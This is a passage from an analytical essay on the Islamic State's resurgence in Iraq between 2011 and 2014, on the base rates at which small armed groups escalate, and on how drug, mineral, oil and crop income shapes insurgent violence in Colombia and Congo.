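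Two of the prison attacks freed large numbers of veterans. In September 2012 about 100 prisoners escaped in Tikrit, reportedly including 47 members of the group who were awaiting execution. On 21 July 2013 the group attacked Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad, with suicide car bombs and mortars, while other fighters blocked the roads to stop reinforcements. More than 500 prisoners escaped, including senior commanders who had been sentenced to death, according to Long War Journal's *Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant claims credit for prison break* (2013). Guards repelled a simultaneous attack on the prison at Taji.

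Counts of the dead in the two attacks differ widely. Long War Journal reports that 26 police and 10 attackers died. The Week's *Iraq's spectacular Abu Ghraib prison break* gives an official toll of 56, including prisoners, and the group's claim that it killed 120 members of government forces. The official toll is consistent with Long War Journal's count if about 20 prisoners died, so the group probably exaggerated.

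If Iraqi intelligence was right that only 700 members remained at the end of 2011, the escape from Abu Ghraib freed more than two-thirds as many men in one night. Not all of the fugitives rejoined, but many had years of experience making bombs or leading fighters. Years of arrests had weakened the group only while the government could hold the men it caught.

Lewis uses the pattern of bombings to trace the group's growth. In the first months it struck many cities on the same day and then paused for weeks, which suggests that a few experts were building all the bombs. By January 2013 separate teams seemed able to choose targets and attack on their own. On 16 January car bombs hit Kurdish party offices in the north, and the next day others killed Shia civilians in two southern cities. Lewis's inference is reasonable, but other armed groups also used car bombs, and the press missed some attacks.

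In July 2013 more than 1,000 people died in violence in Iraq, the highest monthly toll since April 2008. At the end of the month the group announced a new campaign, "The Soldiers' Harvest". Early signs suggested that it now wanted to control important terrain, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *AQI's "Soldiers' Harvest" Campaign*.

### What the Iraqi government contributed

Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's Shia prime minister from 2006 to 2014, had promised the Awakening fighters a place in politics and the security forces. According to the Washington Institute's *Revisiting the Islamic State's 2011-2014 Reemergence*, he came to fear that Sunnis would use these positions to regain power, and his government pushed them aside. Many fighters never received the jobs they expected, which left them without a salary or much protection from the group they had fought on the government's behalf.

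Maliki also targeted Sunni politicians. In December 2011, as the last US troops left, his government arrested the bodyguards of Vice President Tariq al-Hashimi and tortured them. Hashimi fled, and a court sentenced him to death in his absence for supporting terrorism. A year later Maliki moved against Rafi al-Issawi, another leading Sunni politician, and protests spread through the Sunni provinces.

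Security forces raided a protest camp in Hawija in April 2013, and at least 44 people died in the clashes that followed. After the escape from Abu Ghraib, the government launched an operation around Baghdad called "Revenge of the Martyrs". *Prison break and violence levels demand Maliki security response* (Edwards, 2013) reports that the operation's indiscriminate arrests of Sunni men further antagonized Sunnis, while the bombings continued. At the end of December, troops destroyed the main protest camp, in Ramadi.

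Most Sunnis still rejected the group. But when the tribes rose against it in 2006, they had US protection and the prospect of a share in the state. By 2013 they had little reason to expect either.

The army was also much weaker than it looked. Maliki chose commanders for their loyalty, and some officers kept the pay of soldiers who stayed at home or did not exist. In late 2014 his successor, Haider al-Abadi, said an investigation had found 50,000 such "ghost soldiers" on the payroll.

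### Syria and the absorption of rivals

The Syrian uprising that began in 2011 gave the group a safe haven across the border. Baghdadi sent a small team there, which became the Nusra Front, a jihadist group fighting the Syrian government. In August 2012 US officials estimated that al-Qaeda had only a couple of hundred fighters in Syria. Over the next three years many thousands of foreign volunteers crossed the open Turkish border, and the war also supplied weapons and money. In 2011 and 2012 Iraq had 5 to 10 suicide bombings a month. By the summer of 2013 it had about 30, and a US official said most of the bombers were probably coming from Syria.

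In April 2013 Baghdadi announced that the Nusra Front was part of his organization, now called the Islamic State in Iraq and al-Sham (ISIS). Nusra's leader refused to submit to him. Al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, told Baghdadi to stay in Iraq, but Baghdadi refused. Al-Qaeda disowned ISIS in February 2014. By then many of Nusra's foreign fighters had joined Baghdadi, and ISIS had driven other rebels out of Raqqa, which became its Syrian capital.

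Baghdadi's group treated its Iraqi rivals similarly, working with them against a common enemy and later demanding their loyalty. The Awakening, the tribal revolt that had nearly destroyed the group, had also left these rivals too weak to resist by splitting many of them between members who joined the Americans and members who refused. Some of the resulting factions joined the Islamic State, which killed or disarmed others.

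### Fallujah and Mosul

After the Ramadi camp was destroyed, fighting spread through Anbar, and the government pulled the army out of the cities. In the first days of January 2014, ISIS fighters moved into Fallujah and parts of Ramadi. At first they shared Fallujah with tribal fighters and other insurgents, who saw the army as the greater enemy, but within months ISIS dominated the city. The army besieged Fallujah but did not retake it, so ISIS had held a city less than an hour's drive from Baghdad for five months when it attacked Mosul.

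The attack on Mosul began on 6 June 2014, and the city had fallen by 10 June. Most estimates of the attacking force range from 800 to 2,000 men, and supporters inside the city joined them. Baker says the group routed two Iraqi divisions in the north totaling about 30,000 soldiers, but that was their strength on paper. Iraqi officers later said that at most 10,000 soldiers and police were actually in Mosul. By that count, the government outnumbered a force of 1,500 attackers by at most about 7 to 1, rather than the 20 to 1 implied by the paper strength.

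Even a 7-to-1 advantage should have been enough to defend a city. But the most senior generals left on the night of 9 June, and most of their men fled when they found out. The group had also been collecting money and killing officials in Mosul for years, so it knew the city, and many residents feared it more than they trusted the army. It seems to have planned only to take some districts and free prisoners, then gone further when the defense collapsed.

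ISIS captured Tikrit the next day. On 29 June it shortened its name to the Islamic State and declared a caliphate, a single state for all Muslims, with Baghdadi as its ruler. At its peak it held around 100,000 square kilometers of Iraq and Syria, with perhaps 8 million inhabitants. It gained oil fields, bank deposits and a large population to tax, and it took US-made weapons and vehicles from captured bases.

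In September 2014 the CIA estimated that the Islamic State had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters, although other estimates from 2014 and 2015 ranged from 9,000 to 200,000. If it really had only 700 members at the end of 2011, even the CIA's lower figure means that it more than tripled in size every year. The FARC grew by about 19% a year during its fastest decade. But many of the Islamic State's new fighters joined after it started winning, so its size was partly a result of its victories.

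### Planning or opportunity?

Baker attributes the victories to a long campaign that the group designed. In his account, the group attacked the state to show that the government could not protect people, eliminated or absorbed its rivals, and then used the population it controlled to raise money and recruits. It also attacked Shia civilians to provoke the government into repression, which turned Sunnis against the government. The mass arrests of 2013 fit this part of his account well.

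The Washington Institute emphasizes circumstances more. It lists five causes: the US withdrawal and the weakness of Iraq's forces, the group's criminal income, Sunni grievances, the prison breaks, and the war in Syria, which it thinks may have mattered most.

Planning alone cannot explain when the Islamic State recovered, because the group had the same aims in 2010, when it was shrinking, as in 2014. In June 2010 the US commander in Iraq, General Ray Odierno, said that it still wanted the government to fail and a caliphate to replace it, and that it was looking for ungoverned territory. It also already had a bureaucracy and a steady income. Other Sunni insurgents had the same grievances against Maliki and the same border with Syria, but most of them ended up following the Islamic State or disappearing, so circumstances alone don't explain why this group won.

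The order of events suggests that Iraqi politics started the recovery and Syria greatly enlarged it. Deaths in Iraq passed 500 in January 2012, just after the US withdrawal and the move against Hashimi, and violence rose sharply again that June. The large influx of foreign fighters came later. Lewis cautions that the withdrawal, the Hashimi case and the rise in violence came so close together that nobody can prove which caused which.

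The US withdrawal probably mattered, but troop numbers alone were not decisive. The group first grew powerful while more than 100,000 US troops were in Iraq. It declined when those troops worked with Sunnis who knew its members, and by 2014 the Iraqi government had lost the help of both.

### After the caliphate

Holding territory made the Islamic State easier for its enemies to find and attack. US aircraft began bombing it in August 2014, in support of Iraqi troops, Shia militias and Kurdish forces. Iraqi forces retook Fallujah in June 2016 and Mosul in July 2017, after nine months of fighting that destroyed much of the city. Kurdish-led forces took Raqqa that October and the group's last village, Baghuz in eastern Syria, in March 2019. Baghdadi killed himself during a US raid seven months later.

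After the Islamic State lost Mosul and Raqqa, the Washington Institute predicted that any comeback would produce scattered strongholds rather than another large state, because Turkey had tightened its border, Shia militias would react quickly, and Syria's other Sunni rebels would no longer tolerate the group. Even this prediction has proved too pessimistic so far, since the group has not regained any town for long. The institute also warned that militia abuses against Sunnis could bring the group new recruits.

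In 2026 the Islamic State survives in Iraq and Syria as small underground cells, with a few thousand fighters at most, and its branches in Africa are more active than its original core. Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, is the former Nusra leader who refused to submit to Baghdadi in 2013, and his government has joined the coalition against the group. Captured Islamic State members remain a danger. When Sharaa's forces took over much of northeastern Syria early in 2026 from the Kurdish-led forces guarding these prisoners, the United States moved more than 5,000 of the prisoners to prisons in Iraq.

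## How often small armed groups escalate, and why governments miss those that do

At the end of 2011, Iraqi intelligence counted about 700 members of the Islamic State, and the group looked much like other beaten insurgencies. Whether the officials who relaxed were careless depends on how often groups in that condition recover. If only one in fifty does, their decision was reasonable even though it turned out badly.

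The seven groups from the Atlantic pirates to the Islamic State cannot show which is true, because all of them grew. Lessons drawn from them alone have survivorship bias. All seven had some illegal income, for instance, but to judge whether that is a sign of danger in a new gang, a government needs to know what share of groups with illegal income become dangerous. To calculate that share, it would also have to count the gangs that sold drugs for two years and fell apart.

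Records of such failures are scarce. Timothy Wickham-Crowley's standard study of Latin American guerrillas covers only the major movements. Larson and Lewis (2014) point out in *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* that most guerrilla groups that appeared in the region in the 1960s died early and left too few traces to analyze.

### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis, Larson's co-author, was able to count the rebel groups that failed in Uganda. (She is not the Lewis who traced the Islamic State's car bombings.) Uganda gives amnesty to rebels who renounce violence, so former fighters could talk to her freely. She also interviewed intelligence officials and people from the villages where rebels had organized.

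She identified 16 rebel groups that had formed since 1986, when President Yoweri Museveni took power. Four became viable: the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces. None of the other twelve held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two before the government destroyed the group or drove it across a border.

By "viable" Lewis means able to pose at least a minimal threat to the government. Her test, as Larson and Lewis state it, is whether a group kept a base in the country with at least 100 troops for at least three months. A group could pass this test and still be far from forcing the government to change policy.

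The LRA's war with the government eventually displaced an estimated 1.8 million people, but in its first days the group resembled the other fifteen. It had few weapons and tried to win over villagers, often with songs. Lewis argues that a group this small depends above all on secrecy. Villagers soon learn who the rebels are and where they sleep, and even a weak army can destroy a few dozen men once it knows where they are.

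Secrecy is fragile when many people share the secret, because even small individual chances of informing add up. If 200 villagers know about a group and each independently has a 1% chance of informing on it, the chance that nobody informs is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. If each villager's chance falls to 0.2%, the chance that nobody informs rises to 67%.

But villagers don't decide independently, which is central to Lewis's argument. Nobody can yet tell how strong the rebels will become, so people rely on rumors from those they trust, mostly relatives. If villagers hear that the rebels are capable and their cause is just, they are more likely to keep quiet. New rebels therefore look for small, easy victories over government forces to give people good stories to tell, and they seldom use force against civilians.

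Lewis thinks such rumors spread better where most people belong to one ethnic group, because kinship ties there connect more of the population. *Kinship and insurgency*, Merriman's report on a talk Lewis gave in 2020, describes her study of two villages, which found that news traveled eight times more widely in the ethnically homogeneous one. All four viable groups had formed in homogeneous areas.

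With only four successes, other explanations are hard to rule out. Merriman objects that Lewis gives too little weight to what the rebels wanted. One of the groups she compared was fighting to restore a deposed president, Milton Obote, which surely affected how local people saw it. Merriman is also inconsistent about the failures. He places all twelve in ethnically mixed areas but then says that some groups from homogeneous areas failed too. The pattern would be much stronger if all twelve were in mixed areas.

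### Groups missing from the data

Most research on how civil wars start would have missed the majority of these groups. Of the 16, the widely used Correlates of War dataset includes only the LRA, whose war it dates from 1993, five years after the group formed. Uppsala University and the Oslo institute PRIO maintain a more detailed dataset, which lists seven. It includes a conflict only after at least 25 recorded battle deaths in a calendar year. If all four viable groups are among the seven, a researcher using that list would conclude that 57% of groups become viable, rather than 25%.

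The gap is wider elsewhere in the region. Lewis also collected data on 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Only 32% of them appear in the Uppsala–PRIO dataset, according to Gjerløw's review of her book. Lewis found 189 statistical articles on civil conflict in leading journals, and 147 of them relied on one of four datasets with this kind of gap.

Iris Malone, another political scientist, tried to include small groups from around the world. Her *Insurgency Formation and Civil War Onset* counted 963 groups that began violent campaigns between 1970 and 2012, and 25% of them became full insurgencies. This matches the Ugandan figure, but probably by coincidence, because the two studies define success differently.

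A later version of her data gives lower rates. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, examined 1,274 conflicts, each between one armed group and one state. In 260 of these (20.4%), fighting killed at least 25 people in a year. Only 78 (6.1%) reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Even these figures may be too high, since the smallest groups are the easiest to miss. If the researchers missed one harmless group for every group they found, the 6.1% would fall to about 3%.

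### Do 90% of terrorist groups die within a year?

A much-quoted statistic suggests that failure is even more common. In 1992 the political scientist David Rapoport wrote that perhaps 90% of terrorist organizations last less than a year. Dozens of later works repeated the figure, some without the "perhaps".

Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, checked that claim against eight global datasets. The share of groups that lasted no more than a year ranged from 25% to 74% and averaged 52%. It was 25% to 28% in three datasets of about 600 groups each, and 68% to 74% in three others with 2,000 or more groups each.

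Phillips suspects that the three smaller datasets leave out short-lived groups. Without those datasets, the average rises to 68%. But the larger datasets may count one group several times under different names, and they include drug cartels that few people would call terrorists. The true rate is uncertain, though no dataset supports 90%.

The choice of dataset affects ten-year survival rates even more. In one of the smaller datasets, 75% of groups survived the first year and 38% of those reached their tenth, so about 29% of all groups lasted that long. In one of the larger ones, the same calculation gives 6%. A group can survive for decades without becoming more dangerous, so neither figure is a rate of escalation.

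The dataset with the 25% failure rate comes from *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) and covers 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006. By the end of that period, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered and 268 had ended. Of the 268 that ended, 43% had turned to nonviolent politics, 40% had been broken up by police and intelligence agencies, 10% had achieved their goals, and 7% had been defeated by military force.

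In these percentages, "politics" covers peace agreements but also tiny groups that gave up violence, such as a French antiwar group that carried out a few attacks in 2001. "Victory" includes Armenian groups that wanted independence and got it when the Soviet Union collapsed, though they didn't cause the collapse. The 10% of ended groups that won comes to about 27 groups, or 4% of all 648, although some of those still active in 2006 might have won later.

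The sample also overrepresents better-known groups. Jones and Libicki built it from a database that recorded only international attacks before 1998, so a small group that bombed local targets in 1975 and then dissolved was unlikely to be included.

| Study | Groups or conflicts | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 16 groups in Uganda since 1986 | A base with 100 troops for three months | 25% |
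| Malone | 963 groups, 1970–2012 | Full insurgency | 25% |
| Rubin and Malone | 1,274 conflicts, 1970–2012 | 25 battle deaths in a year | 20.4% |
| Rubin and Malone | 1,274 conflicts, 1970–2012 | 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 6.1% |
| Jones and Libicki | 648 groups, 1968–2006 | Achieved its goals | About 4% |

None of these outcomes is quite the same as gaining the power to threaten a state. The last two come closest and suggest a base rate of around one in twenty for recorded political groups. Battle deaths are a poor measure for criminal organizations, though, because they can gain power without fighting battles, as the Sicilian Mafia did when it could choose Palermo's mayors. The rate for street and prison gangs is probably much lower, because there are so many of them and most never matter outside their own neighborhood or prison.

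### Why a good warning sign is usually wrong

Even a reliable warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the base rate is this low. Imagine 100 new groups, of which 5 will escalate. A warning sign appears in 80% of the groups that escalate and in 20% of the rest. It will flag 4 of the 5 dangerous groups and 19 of the 95 others, or 23 in all. The probability that a flagged group escalates is therefore

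$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} = \frac{4}{23} \approx 17\%$$

The sign is still useful, because it raises the estimated risk from 5% to 17%, and only 1 of the 77 groups without it escalates. But an official who always ignores the sign will be right about 19 of the 23 groups that show it. Across all 100 groups, an analyst who never gave a warning would be right about 95, while one who followed the sign would be right about 80. A ministry that judged its analysts only by how often they were right would therefore prefer the one who never gave a warning.

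The result depends heavily on the base rate. At Uganda's rate of 25%, 57% of groups showing the same sign would escalate, but if only 1 group in 100 escalated overall, the figure would be 4%. An analyst who learned about insurgencies from a list of famous ones will therefore overestimate the base rate and trust warning signs far too much.

Whether a 17% risk justifies action depends on how much a response costs compared with an escalation. If a response always worked, acting on every alarm would be worthwhile whenever an escalation cost more than about six times as much as a response. This condition is much easier to meet when the response is assigning a few detectives than when it is deploying an army brigade.

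Support from a foreign government is a warning sign. In Rubin and Malone's sample, 65% of the groups that reached 25 battle deaths in a year had such support at some point, compared with 16% of the rest. Of all the groups with foreign support, 52% reached that threshold.

This overstates how well foreign support predicts escalation, because some groups got their support only after the war had begun. Rubin and Malone cite another dataset in which 64% of the foreign-backed groups that fought civil wars had support before they reached 25 deaths. If the same share applied here, about 40% of the groups that had support while they were still small would have gone on to cross the threshold. That rough estimate would still be about twice the base rate.

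Rubin and Malone also built a statistical model from other characteristics, including whether a group had a political wing or members with combat experience. Given one group that had escalated and one that hadn't, the model would rate the group that had escalated as riskier about 90% of the time. But their data summarize each group's whole history, so a group recorded as having a political wing might have formed it years after the war began. Nobody has shown that the model would work on a group in its first few months.

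### Poor evidence and the rewards of denial

It is often hard to tell early on what kind of group has formed, because new rebels and ordinary bandits behave alike. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025) argues that small, anonymous attacks suit both. Attacking a remote police post gives a group weapons and shows it how quickly the state responds. If nobody claims the attack, the state can't tell what the attackers want. The insurgency in northern Mozambique began with months of unclaimed attacks, which the government at first dismissed as crime. Before El Salvador's civil war, observers could not tell whether guerrillas, criminals or off-duty army officers were committing the violence.

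The paper also cites Malone's finding that about 42% of the groups that later fought large civil wars caused fewer than 25 battle deaths in their first year. Its own 15 case studies all cover groups that became rebels, so they can't show how many bandit groups never did. They do show that a quiet first year is little assurance that a group won't escalate.

In Malone's theory, the main problem is that a group knows more about its own strength than the government does. A government has to divide its police and soldiers among many groups. If it misjudges them, it wastes effort on weak ones and gives a strong one time to grow. Groups may also mislead the government. A weak group gains by exaggerating its strength, as the pirates who claimed 30 companies in 1716 may have been doing, while a strong one may prefer to hide.

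Irajpanah and Malone (2021) argue in *Signal and the Noise* that a group's visible strength is often a poor guide to what it will be able to do later. Because of this uncertainty, officials rely on a "threat schema", a general picture of what a dangerous group looks like. They may pay little attention to a group that doesn't fit the picture, even when the facts about it are known.

Officials may also know the facts and deny them to protect themselves. If they admit that a gang runs the prisons, they concede that the government doesn't control them, and voters will then expect an expensive solution. The consequences of denial usually come later, and a successor may have to deal with them. Some officials also take money or votes from the group.

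### What officials said about the Mafia, the PCC and the Islamic State

The Mafia is the clearest case of denial. In 1949 Italy's interior minister, Mario Scelba, a Sicilian, told the Senate that talk of the Mafia was exaggerated. He joked that Sicilians used the word "mafiosa" for any shapely girl. In 1955 Giuseppe Guido Lo Schiavo, a judge on Italy's highest court, wrote that the Mafia had always respected the courts.

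Neither man could have lacked information about the Mafia. Chief prosecutor Tajani had told parliament about its political protection in 1875. Around 1900 Palermo's police chief, Ermanno Sangiorgi, wrote hundreds of pages on its families and their leaders, but the trial that followed ended in light sentences. Scelba belonged to the Christian Democrats, who were then competing with the Communists for Sicilian votes and had little reason to investigate people who could deliver those votes.

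Officials in São Paulo denied that the PCC existed even as they moved its leaders from prison to prison to break it up. After the revolts of 2001, they stopped denying it and began to claim victory. In late 2002 the head of the state police's organized crime department declared the gang finished. He had some reason to think so, because its founders had just lost power in an internal struggle, but less than four years later the gang brought the city to a standstill.

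US officials seem to have made a more honest mistake about the Islamic State. In December 2011 President Barack Obama told returning troops that they were leaving behind a stable and self-reliant Iraq. In January 2014, after the group had entered Fallujah, he compared it to a junior varsity team, meaning a school's second-string players. He meant that jihadists fighting for local power did not necessarily threaten the United States the way Osama bin Laden had. Obama seems to have relied on a threat schema. He judged the group by its ability to attack America, but its main strength was its ability to take cities in Iraq.

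Some of his intelligence officers had been more worried. In August 2012 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a report saying that the group might declare an Islamic state by uniting with others in Iraq and Syria, though this was raw intelligence and not the agency's settled view. In February 2014 the agency's director told Congress that the group would probably try to take territory that year. The group captured Mosul four months later.

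The Washington Times (2014) contrasted Obama's comparison with a West Point report that traced the group's growth back to 2010. According to the report, the group had assassinated Iraqi soldiers, destroyed their homes and gained control of Mosul's streets at night. These were real signs of strength, but the report came out after Mosul had fallen, when it was much easier to tell which signs had mattered.

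In September 2014 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, admitted that analysts had underestimated the Islamic State and overestimated the Iraqi army's will to fight. The second error was probably more important, because even with an accurate count of the attackers, analysts would not have predicted that the army's generals would leave Mosul during the night. Obama had a political reason to be optimistic, since he had promised to end the war, but that does not explain why so few people outside his government expected the collapse.

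The generals who persuaded Colombia's president not to let the FARC disband in 1975 also seem to have sincerely believed the group was dying. With fewer than a thousand part-time fighters, it may have been, but they were wrong to reject an easy way of making sure.

Elsewhere, poor information was a smaller part of the problem. The British government had a plan to fortify Nassau ten years before the pirates took over, but did not want to pay for it. Colombian officials tolerated the Medellín traffickers when they were bringing in dollars and killing guerrillas. In Mexico, the security minister in charge of fighting the cartels was working for one of them. Better intelligence might have helped against the Islamic State and the FARC, but it would have changed little in these cases unless officials' incentives had also changed.

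### Warnings that did not come true

Officials have also overestimated such threats. In late 2008 the US Joint Forces Command, which planned for future wars, named Pakistan and Mexico as two large states that might suffer a "rapid and sudden collapse". It presented this as a worst case and said collapse was less likely in Mexico than in Pakistan, but newspapers took it as a forecast. In March 2009 the director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, said Mexico was in no danger of becoming a failed state.

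Blair was right. Mexico has held three presidential elections since then. The party in power lost in 2012 and 2018, handing over the presidency peacefully both times, and won in 2024.

The command was right about the violence, since annual murders roughly quadrupled between 2007 and 2021. But it was wrong to treat violence as a sign that the state might collapse, because the cartels needed working ports, roads and banks, and had more to gain from a government they could bribe than from having no government.

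In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that the FARC could win within five years. That warning is harder to judge. The FARC did not win, but partly because of fears like these, Colombia rebuilt its army and the United States paid for much of the equipment. A warning that leads to an effective response will look like a false alarm afterwards. One failed forecast also proves little, because an event correctly given a 10% chance will still not happen nine times out of ten.

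Officials gain from denying a threat, but agencies can gain from exaggerating it. A frightening estimate helps justify a budget or a foreign aid package, and missing a real threat usually hurts an analyst's career more than raising a false alarm. The public therefore often hears politicians play down a problem they are responsible for while the agencies that want money to fight it raise the alarm.

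False alarms are also dangerous if the response is violent. In the example of 100 groups, suppose a government sends the army after all 23 that it flags. If the army stops the 4 dangerous groups but its abuses turn a tenth of the 19 harmless ones into serious insurgencies, the government has removed four threats and created about two. Lewis found something similar in Uganda. According to Merriman, some rebels there acquired their grievances only after the government retaliated for their first attacks.

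False alarms do less harm when a government relies on police and local intelligence rather than soldiers. Jones and Libicki credit the police with ending far more terrorist groups than armies did, and Lewis thinks a state's access to village gossip matters more against new rebels than its military strength. Museveni's government has a security representative in every Ugandan village, and Merriman reports that people there have stopped trying to start rebel groups. The same network helps keep Uganda repressive, with few civil liberties and no strong opposition party. It also has not stopped attacks from abroad. In 2023 the Allied Democratic Forces, by then based in Congo, killed about 40 people in an attack on a Ugandan school near the border.

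## How the source of money shapes a group's growth

By the rough estimate from Rubin and Malone's data, small groups sponsored by a foreign government escalated about twice as often as small groups in general. But most armed groups get their money from drugs, minerals, oil, extortion or ransoms, and the source affects how fast they can grow and how they treat the people around them.

### What makes a resource lootable

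In *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?*, Snyder (2004) defines lootable wealth as high-value goods with low economic barriers to entry. Alluvial diamonds, which lie in riverbeds, are a good example. A miner needs little more than a pick, a shovel and a sieve, and can swallow a stone if soldiers stop him. The deposits are often scattered over so much land that a weak government cannot guard them.

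Oil is much harder for rebels to exploit. Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, points out that large profits from oil or cash crops require control of a national production or distribution system, which rebels lack. They usually have to rely on smaller-scale extortion.

| Source of money | Ease of entry | Steadiness | Visibility to the state | Territory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
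| Taxing drug crops | Easy for armed men in a remote area | Fairly steady | High, since fields show from the air | Yes |
| Drug smuggling | Needs suppliers, routes and buyers | Large profits, sudden losses | Low until a seizure or a killing | Little |
| Alluvial gold and diamonds | Easy | Depends on world prices | Low once the miner has hidden them | Mines or nearby villages |
| Oil | Hard to produce, easier to steal | Steady while pipelines work | High | For production, but not for theft |
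| Extortion | Needs only a believable threat | Steady while the victims stay in business | Low if they keep quiet | A local presence |
| Kidnapping | Easy | Irregular | High | A hiding place |
| Foreign sponsorship | Needs a willing government | Can stop overnight | Often low | None |

These judgments are rough and change with a group's size. A single ransom is unpredictable, but a group that holds many hostages, as the FARC did, can count on regular income. Kidnapping also makes enemies of people who can afford to retaliate, as the M-19 learned when it seized a member of the Ochoa family. Extortion can bring in money for years, though it may depend on a few skilled collectors, as it did for the Islamic State in Mosul.

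Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, found that the number of rebel groups selling contraband rose sharply between the early 1970s and the late 1990s. The end of Cold War subsidies probably explains part of the increase, but the rise began well before the Cold War ended.

### Do resources start wars or prolong them?

In *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (first posted in 2000), the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler argued that opportunity matters more than anger, because many people have grievances but a rebellion also needs money. Using data on 161 countries since 1960, they found that exports of primary commodities, meaning crops and raw materials, were the strongest influence on the risk of civil war. Collier described diamonds as especially useful to guerrillas.

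Fearon reanalyzed their data and found the result fragile. Collier and Hoeffler had divided the years into five-year periods, and gaps in the economic data excluded 27 of their 79 wars. When Fearon used single years, 16 of those wars returned to the sample, and commodity exports no longer significantly predicted when wars began. The export measure was also a poor test of the theory, because it covered mainly oil and cash crops and left out diamonds and drugs.

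Fearon still thinks that rebels who can raise money more easily are probably more likely to start a war, but he doubts that this explains why oil producers have more wars. In his view, oil revenue gives governments less reason to build an effective administration and makes power more worth seizing.

Ross (2004) reviewed 14 statistical studies in *What Do We Know about Natural Resources and Civil War?* and concluded that oil makes wars more likely to begin, especially separatist ones. Gems and drugs do not, but they tend to prolong wars already under way. He found no apparent link between legal crops and civil war. In a companion study of 13 wars, *How Do Natural Resources Influence Civil War?*, Ross (2004) found only one in which rebels had met their start-up costs by selling rights to oil they did not yet control.

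Findings on diamonds have been less consistent. Ross's 2006 study also linked diamond wealth to the start of wars, and *Natural resources and civil conflict* (Rigterink 2010) found stronger evidence for diamonds and oil than for natural resources as a whole. But *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) found robust evidence of harm for only one type of mineral wealth, petroleum, and linked it to the start of conflicts only in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

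The FARC fits Ross's account of drugs. It had been fighting for 18 years when its leaders agreed to tax coca, and it then lasted another 34. But a long war also gives a drug economy time to grow, so it is hard to tell from comparisons between countries whether drugs prolong wars or long wars expand the drug trade. A sudden price change that affects some parts of a country more than others is a better test.

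### Coca, coffee and oil in Colombia

Angrist and Kugler (2008), in *Rural Windfall or a New Resource Curse?*, studied the coca boom that began in Colombia when governments attacked the flights bringing coca paste from Peru and Bolivia. In one department, the price of coca base more than doubled between 1992 and 1994. Angrist and Kugler compared 14 departments that already grew coca with the rest of the country, before and after this change in drug enforcement. Because the enforcement change set off the boom, rising violence in those departments is unlikely to have caused it.

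The boom brought only modest economic gains. Self-employed people earned roughly 14% to 34% more, and teenage boys worked longer hours, but wages did not clearly rise. Violence increased much more. Outside the two departments where the FARC later had its demilitarized zone, the rate of violent death among rural men was about 36% higher in 1995 than the trend elsewhere would imply, and about 49% higher in 1997, though the second figure is less certain. Angrist and Kugler found no clear change among men in towns.

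They think the civil war was the main cause, because ordinary drug crime should mostly kill young men, but men over 35 were affected about as much. The effect also depended on how active armed groups already were. In coca departments where the FARC had been most active in 1994, violent deaths rose by about 80% over the next three years. In the other coca departments, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. When the measure of activity also included attacks by other armed groups, deaths rose in both kinds of department, but more where the groups had been more active. The results are weaker when the model allows for separate trends in different types of department. The results suggest that the money mostly strengthened existing groups, although a death rate is only indirect evidence of a group's size.

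Dube and Vargas (2013) applied a similar method to legal goods in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*. Using data on more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, they tested whether a change in a good's world price affected violence more in places that produced it.

The 68% fall in coffee prices between 1997 and 2003 led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more deaths in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. For oil, rising prices increased violence instead. The 137% rise between 1998 and 2005 led to 14% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality.

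A rise in commodity prices affects both what a man can earn by working and what he can gain by fighting. Suppose a laborer earns 100 a month and an armed group can offer him 90 from what it steals. If coffee prices rise, farmers need more workers and his wage might go up to 130. The group can also take more from richer farmers, but if that lets it offer only 110, he stays on the farm. If oil prices rise instead, his wage hardly changes, because oil fields employ few people. But town governments receive more in royalties, and a group that can extort money from mayors might now offer him 120, which is more than his wage.

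Other evidence fits this explanation. Wages and working hours fell in coffee areas when coffee prices fell, while higher oil prices brought more municipal revenue and more kidnappings of politicians and local leaders. Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, and coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil. Satellite data showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas, so a switch to drug crops does not seem to explain the violence there.

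The size of the coffee effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2009) estimated that the same fall in prices had led to only 4% more guerrilla attacks and 7% more paramilitary attacks. The oil estimate barely changed between versions. These results are consistent with Ross's finding that legal crops have no link with civil war. Growing a lot of coffee may not make a country more likely to have a war, but during a war, a collapse in the coffee price can make recruiting cheaper.

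Coca seems to be an exception. Growing it takes a lot of labor, yet the coca boom made violence worse, probably because armed groups could tax the illegal crop and the state could not. The guerrillas ran what they called an "economic census" to work out how much people owed them. If most of the new income goes to the group and little to the workers, the group can afford more recruits without competing with much higher wages.

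### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

A rise in price can also change how an armed group collects its money. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) studied eastern Congo, where dozens of militias, foreign-backed rebels and army units make money from minerals. Surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites since 1995. They relied on local people's memories, which can be wrong about dates, but checked several accounts of each place against one another.

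Two price rises, neither caused by Congo's armed groups, made the study possible. In 2000, coltan processors rushed to buy the mineral, partly because Sony's new PlayStation 2 used it, and the price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006 and by 2012 was up to six times its earlier level.

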